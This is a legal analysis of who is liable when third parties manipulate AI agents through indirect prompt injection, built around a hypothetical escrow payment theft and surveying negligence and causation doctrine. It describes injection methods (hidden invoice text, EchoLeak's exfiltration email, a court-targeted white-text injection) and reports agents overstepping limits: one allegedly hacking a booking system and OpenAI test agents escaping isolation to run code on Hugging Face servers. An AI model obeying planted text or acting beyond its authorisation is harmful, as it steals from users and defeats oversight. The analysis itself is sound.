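# Who Bears Liability When a Third Party Manipulates a Deployed AI Agent

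## How outsiders manipulate AI agents, and who can be sued

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps and acts through tools. Unlike a chatbot, which writes answers for a person to read, an agent can send email, move money or run code itself, often with nobody checking each step. Businesses have begun to connect agents to inboxes, customer records and bank accounts. As a result, a thief with no access to a company's systems can write instructions into a document or web page and have the company's agent carry them out when it reads them.

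The person who planted the text is the wrongdoer, but victims rarely find that person and even more rarely collect damages. The victim then bears the loss unless a court shifts it to the company that built the agent, the business that deployed it, or the individual who was using it. American courts have almost no experience with disputes over AI agents, but they have long handled comparable ones involving landlords whose tenants were burgled and retailers whose customers lost card numbers to hackers.

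### Why an agent follows text that it should only read

A language model predicts what should come next from one long sequence of text. By the time an agent acts, that sequence holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched to do the job, such as emails, web pages or PDFs. The lawyers Bush and Gray (2026) explain in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that instructions and outside text arrive in a single stream. Nothing inside the model reliably makes it treat the outside text only as data rather than as instructions.

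SQL injection is a related flaw in older software. An attacker types database commands into a web form that expects a surname, for example, and a badly written site runs them. Engineers learned to prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that a surname can never become a command. Ordinary language doesn't separate the two. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that a prompt is free-form prose, and a program cannot check prose against a fixed format. Developers can label outside text and train a model to disregard orders inside it, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out. Limits set outside the model, on what the agent may do after it reads something, are more dependable.

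Security specialists call the attack indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. (In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system.) In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the software developer Willison (2025) describes a "lethal trifecta" for data theft, made up of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a channel for sending data out. Theft of money requires less, since the agent only has to read strangers' documents and be able to make payments.

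### From a planted sentence to a missing $500,000

In a hypothetical case, an escrow firm licenses an AI agent to handle its payments. The firm holds clients' money until a deal closes and then pays it out. A software company built the agent on another company's language model, and the escrow firm has connected the agent to its email, client ledger and bank.

An attacker emails the firm an invoice. It looks like a routine bill, but the file also contains text that software can read but people can't see, directing payment of a large sum to an account the attacker controls. That afternoon, an employee asks the agent to process the day's invoices. The agent adds the file's full text to its model's input, which now contains both the employee's request and the attacker's instruction. The model has no reliable way to distinguish the order from the content. It plans a transfer, which the agent submits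 with the firm's valid credentials, so the bank sees a customer making a payment. The transfer takes $500,000 of one client's money out of the escrow account, and the attacker has moved it elsewhere by the time the firm reconciles its books.

Nobody guessed a password or broke into a server. The client has a contract with the escrow firm but not with the developer. It lost money but suffered no injury or property damage.

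The sum is invented, but security researchers reported real examples of such planted text in April 2026. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, Khanna's article for the *Cornell Policy Review*, describes what they found, including payment links with full directions for a $5,000 PayPal transaction and hidden web-page comments telling agents to leak login credentials. Finding such text does not establish that any agent obeyed it.

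### The parties

| Party | Role | In the escrow case |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Plants the instructions | Sender of the invoice |
| Model developer | Supplies the underlying language model | The company whose model the agent runs on |
| Developer | Builds and supplies the agent | The software company that licensed it to the firm |
| Tool provider | Runs a service through which the agent acts | The bank, for payments |
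| Deployer | Puts the agent to work and decides what data, tools and permissions it gets | The escrow firm |
| User | Gives the agent its task | The firm's employee |
| Victim | Suffers the loss | The client |

One company can fill several of these roles. A business that builds its own agent is both developer and deployer, and the deployer is often also the victim. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* also lists the cloud company that hosts a model. Axios says open models, which any business can build on, make it even harder to decide who should pay.

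The agent cannot be a defendant. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, whose analysis was reported by the trade publication PYMNTS, thinks courts are unlikely to treat an AI system as a legal actor in its own right. It expects them to ask whether the company or person that deployed the agent authorised its conduct. In the escrow case the answer is unclear, because the firm that deployed the agent authorised it to pay invoices but would never have authorised this payment. The client can sue that firm on their contract. It can sue the developer only under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which requires no contract, and the most likely claims are negligence and product liability.

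### Misuse, and agents that go wrong unprompted

An agent is manipulated when an outsider, someone other than its user or deployer, causes it to act against the interests of the user, the deployer or a third party. Agents also do harm without any outsider. If a user orders an agent to break into a competitor's server, the user is the wrongdoer and can usually be traced. Sometimes nobody gives a harmful order. Axios reports that a user in Australia wanted a place in a full fitness class, and the user's agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took the place from someone who had reserved it.

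A much larger example came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, under reduced safeguards, in an environment its engineers had tried to isolate from the internet. The agents got out, found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and ran code on dozens of its servers, largely to find answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as "dangerous actions that no human directed". The agents also showed the weakness behind prompt injection. They left notes for one another on an improvised message board and did not consistently distrust the goals they found there. When one agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

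A public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the suit meritless. In November, four advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) defines agents in OpenAI's own words, as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". California's attorney general filed a separate case on 16 November, seeking $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026).

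Courts may learn a good deal about agents from these cases, in which an agent misbehaves unprompted, but the cases don't raise the central difficulty of manipulation. When an outsider hijacks an agent, a criminal's act comes between the company's choices and the harm, so the company can argue that the criminal alone caused the loss.

### EchoLeak: a serious flaw with no known victim

In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that they could extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and other Office programs, by sending a single email that the recipient did not have to open. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes an email that posed as ordinary office material, such as a guide for new staff. When the recipient later asked Copilot about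 that subject, Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions inside it and sent private information to an outside server. The researchers got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions and its controls on outgoing links and images.

Microsoft fixed the flaw, which the researchers named EchoLeak, on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install. The flaw scored 9.3 on the industry's ten-point severity scale, and Microsoft said that no attacker had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

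Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection weaponised to take data from a production system. That is true only if a researchers' demonstration counts, because Reddy and Gujral's timeline records no criminal use. Without a victim, there was nobody to sue. A theft in March 2025 would have raised the harder question of what Microsoft owed its customers during the months when it knew of the flaw but had not finished fixing it.

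### Binance: an enormous loss and an uncertain role for AI

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to the company's incident report, summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool in June. Binance detected the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who else worked with that engineer. In September they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of systems that two wallet developers used. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script and began emptying wallets.

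Binance pledged to cover all customer losses. By 3 November it had replaced 98% of the affected assets and rebuilt the AI tool, according to the CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). The deployer absorbed the loss voluntarily, so its customers had little reason to sue.

Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the Binance hack. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames employees' use of AI to write code, because the engineer in June was trying to install an AI coding tool. That seems a stretch, since a search for any other popular program could have led to the same malicious advertisement. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes nearly the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools,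 expert says*. Segal says that only the attackers' use of the victim's own AI was new, and that the other steps, from the fake recruiter to an over-broad deployment permission, were classic techniques, none of which "required a model."

Segal's reading fits the published sequence of events better, but neither reading establishes what the tool contributed. Constantin's summary does not explain how the attackers used it. If they gave it orders from the engineer's hijacked computer, the tool followed commands that appeared to come from its authorized user, and no planted text was involved. That would still be manipulation by an outsider, but not indirect prompt injection. In a lawsuit, the parties would argue mainly over whether the attackers could have reached the two developers' systems without the tool.

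### Why the attacker seldom pays

The FBI attributes the Binance theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denies it. A civil judgment against such a group would be worth very little. By 3 November, freezes and interceptions had caught about $2.85 billion, less than half of what the thieves took, and few victims can organize a recovery effort that large.

People who plant instructions under their own names can be punished. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, decided on 6 August 2026, a Connecticut judge sanctioned a litigant who had used white text on a white background in his motions to tell any AI reviewing them to agree with his arguments. The judge had noticed odd blank spaces while reading the motions on paper. Elliott lost the right to file electronically, in what Bush and Gray believe is the first American decision to punish a prompt injection aimed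 at a court. In May a Brazilian tribunal had fined two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim for a similar trick. Both courts knew whom to punish because the culprits were appearing before them, which someone who sends a false invoice takes care to avoid.

The main federal computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have, and it lets victims sue them. Khanna argues that planted text falls into a gap in the statute. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court treated authorisation as a yes-or-no question of whether a person may enter a given part of a system. The agent, not the person who planted the instruction, enters the system, and it uses valid credentials to reach parts it is allowed to enter. Another provision covers anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information,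 code, or command" and so intentionally damages a computer, but Khanna questions whether a sentence of plain English qualifies.

The gap is probably narrower than Khanna suggests. He objects that an agent cannot form the intent the statute requires, but a prosecutor would look to the intent of the person who wrote the instruction, and federal law already punishes anyone who wilfully causes another to commit the prohibited act. SQL injection also uses an input that is open to the public, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr, whom Khanna cites, still regards it as unauthorised. An attacker who emails an invoice has transmitted something to the victim, but it is harder to argue this of an attacker who puts text on their own web page. Whoever diverts an escrow payment by deceit has very likely committed wire fraud, which requires no unauthorised access.

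Courts have not settled whose permission an agent needs. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge found that Comet, an AI browser, had probably broken federal and state hacking laws by entering Amazon accounts with the users' consent but without Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). On 5 August an appeals court found Amazon unlikely to succeed on a claim in the dispute, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

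The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's civil provision matters more for the escrow client. It bars suits over the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware. The client could sue the attacker under the Act, if anyone could find the attacker, but could not sue the developer for negligently designing an agent that is easy to manipulate.

### What the client would have to prove

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. The client's main claim against the developer would then be negligence.

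A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care, and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. The breach must have in fact caused the claimant a kind of harm that the law compensates, and the causal link must be close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have applied those elements to a manipulated agent. In *Elliott*, the person who planted the text was punished. In *OpenEvidence v. Doximity*, filed in Massachusetts in June 2025, the plaintiff alleges that prompt injection was used to extract its trade secrets, so the alleged attacker is again the defendant. PYMNTS reports that a court has let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a maker of personnel software, on the theory that its AI screening tool acted as an agent of employers. That suggests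 some willingness to let plaintiffs sue the supplier and not only the deployer, but no outsider had tampered with the tool. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. A judge hearing the escrow client's claim would have to reason from older cases about people who failed to prevent someone else's crime.

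## The duty to protect people from other people's crimes

American law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from a criminal. Someone who sees a thief steal a wallet on a train can keep quiet without being liable to the victim. The rule is a serious problem for the escrow client, because the negligence claim fails if the developer owed the client no duty, however carelessly the developer built the agent. A judge decides whether a duty existed, often before the developer has had to hand over any documents.

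There are two main exceptions. First, a business may have to protect people with whom it has a special relationship, as a hotel has with its guests, a railway with its passengers and an employer with its staff. A special relationship with the criminal can also create a duty, but nobody in the escrow case has any control over the attacker. Second, a defendant may owe a duty because its own conduct created or increased the danger. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, describes this as conduct that exposes someone to "a recognizable high degree of risk of harm" from another person's misconduct.

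Creating a risk can be hard to distinguish from failing to remove one. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), which quotes that passage, draws on two older cases about property. A landlord does not create the general danger that criminals pose to tenants, but an owner who lets a building become so derelict that it invites intruders does create a danger, and may be liable for what they do to the neighbours. The escrow firm looks more like the owner of the derelict building, because nobody could take a client's money by getting software to read a document until the firm connected an agent to both its inbox and its bank.

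### Crime on business premises

Courts developed much of this law in suits by people who were robbed or assaulted in shops, car parks and apartment buildings. A business has to protect its customers only from crime it could foresee, and state courts have never agreed on how to judge what was foreseeable. The first victim of a new kind of attack would fare very differently under their three main tests.

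Under the narrowest test, known as prior similar incidents, the victim must show that much the same kind of crime had already happened on or near the premises. Courts consider how many earlier crimes there were, how recent they were and how similar. Applied strictly, the test means that the first victim always loses, so much depends on how broadly a court defines "similar". A court that required an earlier theft through a hijacked payment agent might find none, but it would find decades of cases if it counted forged invoices in general. EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, not a crime, and the hidden PayPal instructions that Khanna described had no known victim.

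Other courts look at the totality of the circumstances, including the nature of the business, its location, warnings it had received and earlier crimes of other kinds. In *Sturbridge Partners v. Walker* (1997), the Supreme Court of Georgia held that burglaries at an apartment complex could have alerted the landlord to the risk of a later rape. Under this test, the escrow client could point to published research, the developer's own security testing and Microsoft's advisory on EchoLeak, and could win even if they were the first person to lose money. Businesses complain, with some reason, that they cannot tell in advance what such a broad test will require.

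California, Tennessee and Louisiana are among the states that balance the likelihood and gravity of the crime against the burden of preventing it. The Supreme Court of Louisiana adopted this test in *Posecai v. Wal-Mart Stores* (1999), after a robber took a shopper's jewellery in a Sam's Club car park. The court held that the store did not have to pay for security patrols, because there had been few earlier crimes there. The test helps the escrow client because some precautions take little effort. A payment to an unfamiliar account can be held until an employee confirms it by phone, and a modest risk is enough to justify that.

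Defendants also cannot claim for long that the danger was unknown. Microsoft learned of EchoLeak in January 2025, so a firm that connects an agent to its bank account in December 2026 will struggle to make that argument.

### Companies that held the victim's data

The nearest precedents to the escrow case come from data breaches, in which a company's weak security lets an outsider harm people who trusted the company with something valuable. In *Dittman*, the most important of these, thieves stole the records of all 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a hospital group in Pittsburgh, and used them to file false tax returns. UPMC had required its employees to supply the information, which included Social Security numbers and bank details. The employees alleged that UPMC kept it on internet-connected computers without proper encryption, firewalls or authentication.

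Two lower courts rejected the suit. The trial judge feared "hundreds of thousands of lawsuits" and saw no generally accepted standard for protecting data. The intermediate appeals court thought it unnecessary to make employers pay for better security when no system could prevent every breach.

The state's supreme court overturned those rulings in November 2018. It said it was applying an old duty to new facts. Under that duty, anyone who acts must take reasonable care not to expose others to unreasonable risks arising from the act, and UPMC had acted by collecting the data and storing it insecurely. The thieves' crime did not remove the duty, because a cybercriminal might exploit the alleged weaknesses. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2019), no state supreme court had previously recognised a negligence duty to safeguard personal information outside health care.

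A separate opinion in the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (2018) agreed that UPMC owed a duty but objected to deriving it from one owed to the public at large, and would have based it instead on the special relationship between an employer and its staff. The choice matters to the escrow client because a duty based on a special relationship would apply to the escrow firm but probably not to a developer that has never dealt with the client. A duty based on creating a risk could apply to both.

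Georgia law is less promising, because the state's supreme court disapproved in 2019 of any general duty "to all the world". Even so, a former restaurant worker won an appeal under Georgia law in *Carlos Ramirez v. The Paradies Shops, LLC* (2023), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Ramirez left his job in 2014, and Paradies, which runs airport shops, later bought his old employer and its records. In October 2020, ransomware attackers took Social Security numbers from files covering more than 76,000 people. Ramirez then learned that unemployment claims he had not made had been filed in his name in two states.

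The trial judge dismissed the suit because Ramirez had not alleged that Paradies had any particular reason to expect an attack. The appeals court reversed the dismissal of the negligence claim, relying on the employment relationship and on the "potentially dangerous situation" that Paradies had created by leaving a large database unsecured. The court did not require Ramirez to allege prior similar incidents. It reasoned that a company with more than 10,000 employees and $1 billion in sales could have foreseen an attack, and that victims cannot be expected to know a company's security history before they have seen its files.

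Customers as well as employees can bring such claims. In August 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania applied *Dittman* to the staff and patrons of a Philadelphia casino, from which a ransomware group had allegedly stolen about 2.5 terabytes of files. Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that the judge let the negligence claim proceed but dismissed most of the others, including breach of implied contract and breach of fiduciary duty.

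These rulings help the client mainly against the deployer. The escrow firm took custody of the client's money, knew whose money it was and chose to put an agent in charge of it. Losing money rather than data hardly seems a reason to expect less care from the firm, though it could raise that objection. The more serious problem is that the plaintiffs in all three cases won only the right to continue their suits. At that stage judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, and the Eleventh Circuit warned Ramirez that "getting past summary judgment may prove a tougher challenge."

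### Suppliers the victim had never dealt with

The developer will say that it never met the client, held the client's money or made the client any promises. At least three technology suppliers have made similar arguments since 2020, and each failed to get the negligence claims against it dismissed.

The consultancy Accenture had run computer systems for Starwood hotels since 2009, and it kept managing the guest reservation database after Marriott bought Starwood in 2016. Hackers extracted data from the database for more than four years, in a breach that affected at least 383 million guest records. Guests sued both Accenture and Marriott. The federal district court in Maryland let their negligence claims proceed under the laws of Maryland, Connecticut and Florida (*In re Marriott International*, 2020).

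The guests' claim was hardest to make under Maryland law. The state's highest court had held in 2013 that a tavern that kept serving a drunk customer owed no duty to a family injured when that customer drove. The court reasoned that because the tavern did not control the driver, it did not matter whether it had created the risk actively or passively. The judge therefore rejected the guests' argument that Accenture owed them a duty because it had created the danger, but found a duty in the federal ban on unfair business practices. Under Florida law, by contrast, the judge accepted that carelessly running a client's security could itself create the risk.

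Accenture's contract with Starwood weakened its position because, according to the guests, it promised to protect the personal information of "guests" and "customers" with at least reasonable care. Accenture could therefore hardly call the guests unforeseeable strangers. An agent's developer may have made no comparable promise, since it sells a tool for paying invoices, not a service for guarding clients' money. The escrow client would want to check the licence agreement and the sales material for such a promise. No appeal court has endorsed the ruling on duty. The US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *Maldini v. Marriott International Inc* (2025) reversed the certification of the class actions against both companies, but because of Marriott's class-action waivers.

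Accellion looks more like an agent's developer, because it sold software. Businesses used its File Transfer Appliance to send sensitive files, and after a breach, people whose data was in those files sued. In October 2024 a federal court in California refused for the second time to dismiss their negligence claim. According to the litigation blog Inside Class Actions, the court found a special relationship because the plaintiffs depended on Accellion and could not have protected themselves by being vigilant, Accellion controlled the software, possible claimants were limited to people whose data passed through it, and Accellion profited from the arrangement.

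Most of that reasoning applies here too. The escrow client could not inspect the agent, the developer earns a fee from it, and the possible claimants are people whose money the firm has let the agent access. The developer's control is less certain. It can change the agent's behaviour overnight if it hosts the agent, but not if it hands over a copy for the firm to run and modify. The deployer may still face claims even if the supplier is sued. Flagstar, a bank that used Accellion's software, also had to face some of its customers' claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flagstar Bank Customers Advance Suit Over Accellion Data Breach* (2025).

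The case with the most similar facts concerns stolen money. Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender, kept assets on a platform called BadgerDAO, which used the internet security company Cloudflare. Celsius had no contract with Cloudflare. It alleges that in September 2021 a flaw in Cloudflare's system let a hacker obtain an API key, a credential that programs use to access a service. The hacker went unnoticed for more than two months and then began diverting funds. Celsius lost more than $50 million. It says Cloudflare knew of the flaw and never warned the platform's users, while Cloudflare says it responded to a public forum discussion of the flaw and fixed it within two days.

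In May 2025, in *Meghji v. Spadafora*, the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York rejected Cloudflare's argument that it owed Celsius no duty. The judge wrote that a company may owe a duty if it takes on the job of providing security and is better placed than anyone else to stop a predictable loss to a limited group. The judge allowed claims of negligence and gross negligence to proceed.

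The escrow client's lawyers would surely cite this ruling first, because it concerns a theft of money from someone who had no contract with the supplier. But it is an unpublished decision by a bankruptcy judge on untested allegations, and for its general principle it cites a decision against gun makers that a higher court later vacated. A developer whose agent only processes invoices would also try to distinguish all three cases, because Cloudflare was in the security business, Accenture was partly in it, and Accellion advertised secure transfers.

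A contract with the supplier can leave a victim worse off. Bloomberg Tax's *Court Affirms DigitalOcean's Arbitration Win in Crypto-Hack Case* (2026) describes a cloud company's customer who lost $6.87 million in cryptocurrency to a hacker and recovered nothing because the terms of service divided responsibility for security.

### When the victim has lost only money

The client's largest obstacle may be that its missing $500,000 is a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss without injury or property damage. Negligence law readily compensates people for injuries, damaged property, and the expenses that follow from them, but it often gives nothing for pure economic loss.

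Yale law professor Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the rule with two cases. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a company that had hired a steamboat could not recover from the dry dock whose workers carelessly dropped the boat's propeller, because the company did not own the boat. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make accountants pay a lender that had lost money by relying on their careless audit. Courts have feared liability with no predictable end, because a misleading audit can reach any number of people, while physical damage usually affects a limited number.

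The rule also stops people who have a contract from using negligence law to get more than the contract gives them. This barely helps the escrow firm, since the client can sue it under their contract, but the developer can use the same argument. In 2018 a federal appeals court refused to let banks recover their losses from Schnuck Markets, a grocery chain, after hackers stole its customers' card details. The card networks' contracts already connected the banks to the retailer, and the court limited the banks to the remedies in those contracts. The developer would argue that the client chose its escrow firm and could have asked it for a guarantee.

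The result may depend on which state's law applies. In Pennsylvania, it depends on the source of the duty, as Fisher Phillips' *Data Breach Liability for Pennsylvania Employers Expands* explains. The other three entries in the table follow the Maryland federal court's account in the Accenture ruling.

| State | When negligence law allows recovery of a purely financial loss | The client's best argument against the developer |
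|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | The defendant breached a duty that exists independently of any contract | Releasing an easily hijacked agent created a risk, as storing data insecurely did in *Dittman* |
| Maryland | The victim had a contract with the defendant, or an equally close "intimate nexus" | The developer knew that the firm's clients would depend on the agent |
| Connecticut | The duty does not come solely from a contract, and public policy favours imposing it | The loss followed directly from the agent's failure, and liability would encourage safer design |
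| Florida | The bar now covers only product liability, but the parties still need some link | The developer built the agent to move money belonging to people like the client |

Under Florida's rule, a client who describes the agent as a defective product may unintentionally bring back the bar that a negligence claim avoids.

Elsewhere, the client would have to find an exception. Many states let people recover if they relied on careless information from a professional, such as an architect whose plans understated the difficulty of a job. The escrow client did not rely on any statement by the developer and may not have known that the developer existed. The client could also argue that it lost property, because the firm was holding an identifiable sum on its behalf. Marriott's guests made a similar argument about the value of their personal data, and the judge left the question open. The client's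 argument is stronger, but a bank balance is legally a debt that the bank owes, and a court might not treat its disappearance as damage to property.

The Cloudflare ruling is less helpful here than its facts suggest, because the judge treated the missing $50 million as sufficient damage without discussing the economic-loss rule. Another judge could accept the opinion's entire analysis of duty and still dismiss the escrow client's claim under that rule.

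### A wider duty, and how far it would reach

Ramakrishnan thinks the present rule produces absurd results when AI agents commit wrongs of their own. If a stock trader's parrot escapes and squawks what sound like market tips, the trader owes nothing to a listener who loses money by following them. Ramakrishnan points out that under orthodox doctrine, the developer of an agent that defrauds people likewise owes the victims nothing, even if the developer never tested the agent for dishonesty.

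His remedy is a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. He argues that leading developers have already promised governments to guard against such behaviour, that the public depends on their care, and that developers made the agent and its dispositions. He also cites a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee responsible, although the loss was purely financial. The bank allegedly knew, or should have known, that the employee was likely to commit fraud.

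The proposal fits a manipulated agent poorly because the attacker commits the fraud. The escrow agent resembles an honest clerk who has paid a forged invoice, whereas an agent that invents a fraud to keep its user's business profitable resembles a dishonest employee. Ramakrishnan expressly rejects a general duty not to enable other people's fraud. He says that under such a duty, a programmer who teaches a young person to code could be sued whenever the pupil turns to online crime.

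The escrow developer did more than teach, since its product made the payment. The client might also invoke conversion, the tort of wrongly taking control of someone else's property, which people can commit in good faith. On that view, the agent's payment would have been a tort if a clerk had made it. But a duty that covered honest mistakes would be much broader than one aimed at fraud and other serious wrongdoing, so courts would hesitate to adopt it.

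In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns sued gun makers, arguing that careless marketing had helped criminals get the guns. New York's highest court held that the gun makers owed them no duty. It said a plaintiff must show a duty owed to them in particular, because otherwise a defendant could face "limitless liability to an indeterminate class of persons".

Unlike a gun maker, a developer that hosts an agent knows which business is using it, can update it after the sale and can switch it off. Courts could also limit the duty to people whose money or data the deployer has put within the agent's reach, much as the Cloudflare judge quoted *Hamilton* and then found a sufficiently limited group. That duty would cover the escrow client but not a stranger deceived by emails that a hijacked agent sends, and *Hamilton* remains a formidable precedent against that stranger's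 claim.

Singapore's Court of Appeal instead adopted a single test for all kinds of loss, including purely financial loss, in *Spandeck Engineering v Defence Science & Technology Agency* (2007). A defendant owes a duty of care if the harm was foreseeable, the parties were sufficiently close, and public policy does not weigh against a duty. Closeness, which lawyers call proximity, depends partly on whether the defendant took on responsibility for the claimant and whether the claimant relied on it. Spandeck, a building contractor, claimed that the agency's certifier had undervalued its work. It lost partly because its contract already provided for such disputes.

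In Singapore, the escrow client would therefore not need an exception to a general bar, but it would still have to show a close enough connection with each defendant. It could easily show one with the escrow firm. The claim against the agent's developer would be uncertain, but stronger if the developer had designed the agent specifically to handle clients' funds. The model developer, which may never have heard of the escrow firm, would have the best chance of avoiding a duty.

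## When the attacker's crime ends the defendant's liability

Even if a judge accepts that the developer owed the escrow client a duty of care and a jury finds that the developer built the agent carelessly, the developer can argue that the thief caused the $500,000 loss. If the court treats the theft as a superseding cause, a later act that relieves an earlier careless party of liability, the client recovers nothing from the developer. The developer remains liable if the court treats the theft as merely an intervening act.

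The developer can contest liability without denying that its carelessness played a part. A cause in fact is anything without which the harm would not have happened, and an agent that obeys a planted instruction easily qualifies. But causes in fact go back without end. *Brenda Snell v. Norwalk Yellow Cab, Inc., et al* (Connecticut Supreme Court, 2019) repeats an old remark that nobody would ever suffer an injury "but for the creation of this world". Courts therefore also require a closer link, called proximate cause. Defendants in hacking cases usually dispute proximate cause by blaming the hacker.

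### From an automatic excuse to a question of risk

Judges once treated a crime as a superseding cause simply because it was a crime. They reasoned that every injury had one final cause, and that only the person responsible for it should pay. Goldberg and Zipursky's *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (2009) illustrates this theory with a train driver who fails to sound the horn at a crossing. A careless motorist then pushes another car onto the track, and the train kills the person inside. Under the old theory, the train driver's employer owed nothing, even if the horn would have saved the victim, because the motorist's act came later.

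A victim could often collect the whole loss from any one of the people at fault, so a slightly careless defendant might pay for everything. According to the Connecticut Supreme Court, the superseding cause rule developed partly to soften that result.

But some judges recognized a century ago that the rule could not cover every crime. In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a conductor put a passenger off a train at an unsafe place between stops, and strangers raped her as she walked to a station. Virginia's highest court accepted that a stranger's independent act normally ends a defendant's responsibility, but it held the railway liable because the conductor was careless in exposing her to exactly that danger.

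The Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965, turned the exception into two general rules. Section 448 keeps the old position that a third person's crime is a superseding cause, even if the defendant's carelessness gave the criminal the opportunity. The exception applies if the defendant realised, or should have realised, that its carelessness might create such an opportunity and that somebody might take it. Courts judge this by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time of its careless conduct. A developer that sold a copy of an agent in 2023 and never touched it again can therefore rely on the state of knowledge in 2023. If the developer instead hosts the agent and updates it every month, it is still making choices in December 2026, and those choices are judged by what it should know by then.

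Under section 449, a crime does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that crime is "the hazard or one of the hazards which makes the actor negligent". For example, a warehouse keeper who leaves the door open overnight is negligent only because this exposes the goods to thieves. If a theft excused the keeper, the duty to lock the door would be worthless, because the keeper would escape liability whenever a thief took the goods.

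The rule protects defendants whose carelessness had nothing to do with crime. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, somebody carelessly leaves a hole in a pavement. The person who left the hole is liable if a passer-by clumsily knocks a pedestrian into it, but not if the passer-by pushes the pedestrian in on purpose. The injuries are identical, but people are expected to cover holes because of the risk of accidental falls, not the risk of deliberate attacks.

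Real cases can be harder to decide, and the Connecticut court contrasts two of its own. A department store could be liable for the murder of a customer during a botched robbery in its car park, because the store had neglected lighting and security in an area with a high crime rate. A landowner was not liable for a sexual assault behind overgrown bushes, because a reasonable owner trims bushes for reasons other than preventing violent crime, and the landowner had no indication that bushes attract violent criminals.

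The escrow client's case looks more like the car park. An agent that reads strangers' documents and can pay out money without review is dangerous largely because a stranger might write a document to exploit it. If the client persuades a jury that omitting the safeguard was careless for that reason, the client has almost defeated the superseding-cause defence as well. The defence would be harder to defeat if the client could prove only unrelated carelessness, such as software that sometimes rounded invoices up by a few cents.

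### What the newer Restatement changed

The Restatement (Third) drops the word "superseding" from its rules. Under section 34, published in 2010, a defendant whose carelessness combines with someone else's independent act is liable only for harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". Section 19 adds that conduct can be careless because it foreseeably "combines with or permits" another person's misconduct. Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause*, a set of teaching materials, says this approach leads to much the same conclusions as sections 448 and 449 of the Restatement (Second).

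Under Section 448, a third party's crime ends the defendant's liability unless an exception applies. The newer Section 34 applies the same test to a crime as to a storm or a clumsy motorist. The test is whether the harm came from the risk that made the defendant's conduct careless. That is usually a question of fact for the jury, so a judge has less scope to dismiss a claim simply because a criminal was involved.

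The escrow client can't rely directly on section 34, because it belongs to a volume on liability for physical and emotional harm and the client lost only money, though a court might apply its reasoning by analogy. Many courts also still use the older language of superseding cause, some deliberately. Connecticut's judges noted in *Snell* that they had been moving towards the newer approach but declined to abandon superseding cause altogether.

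### What a California defendant must prove

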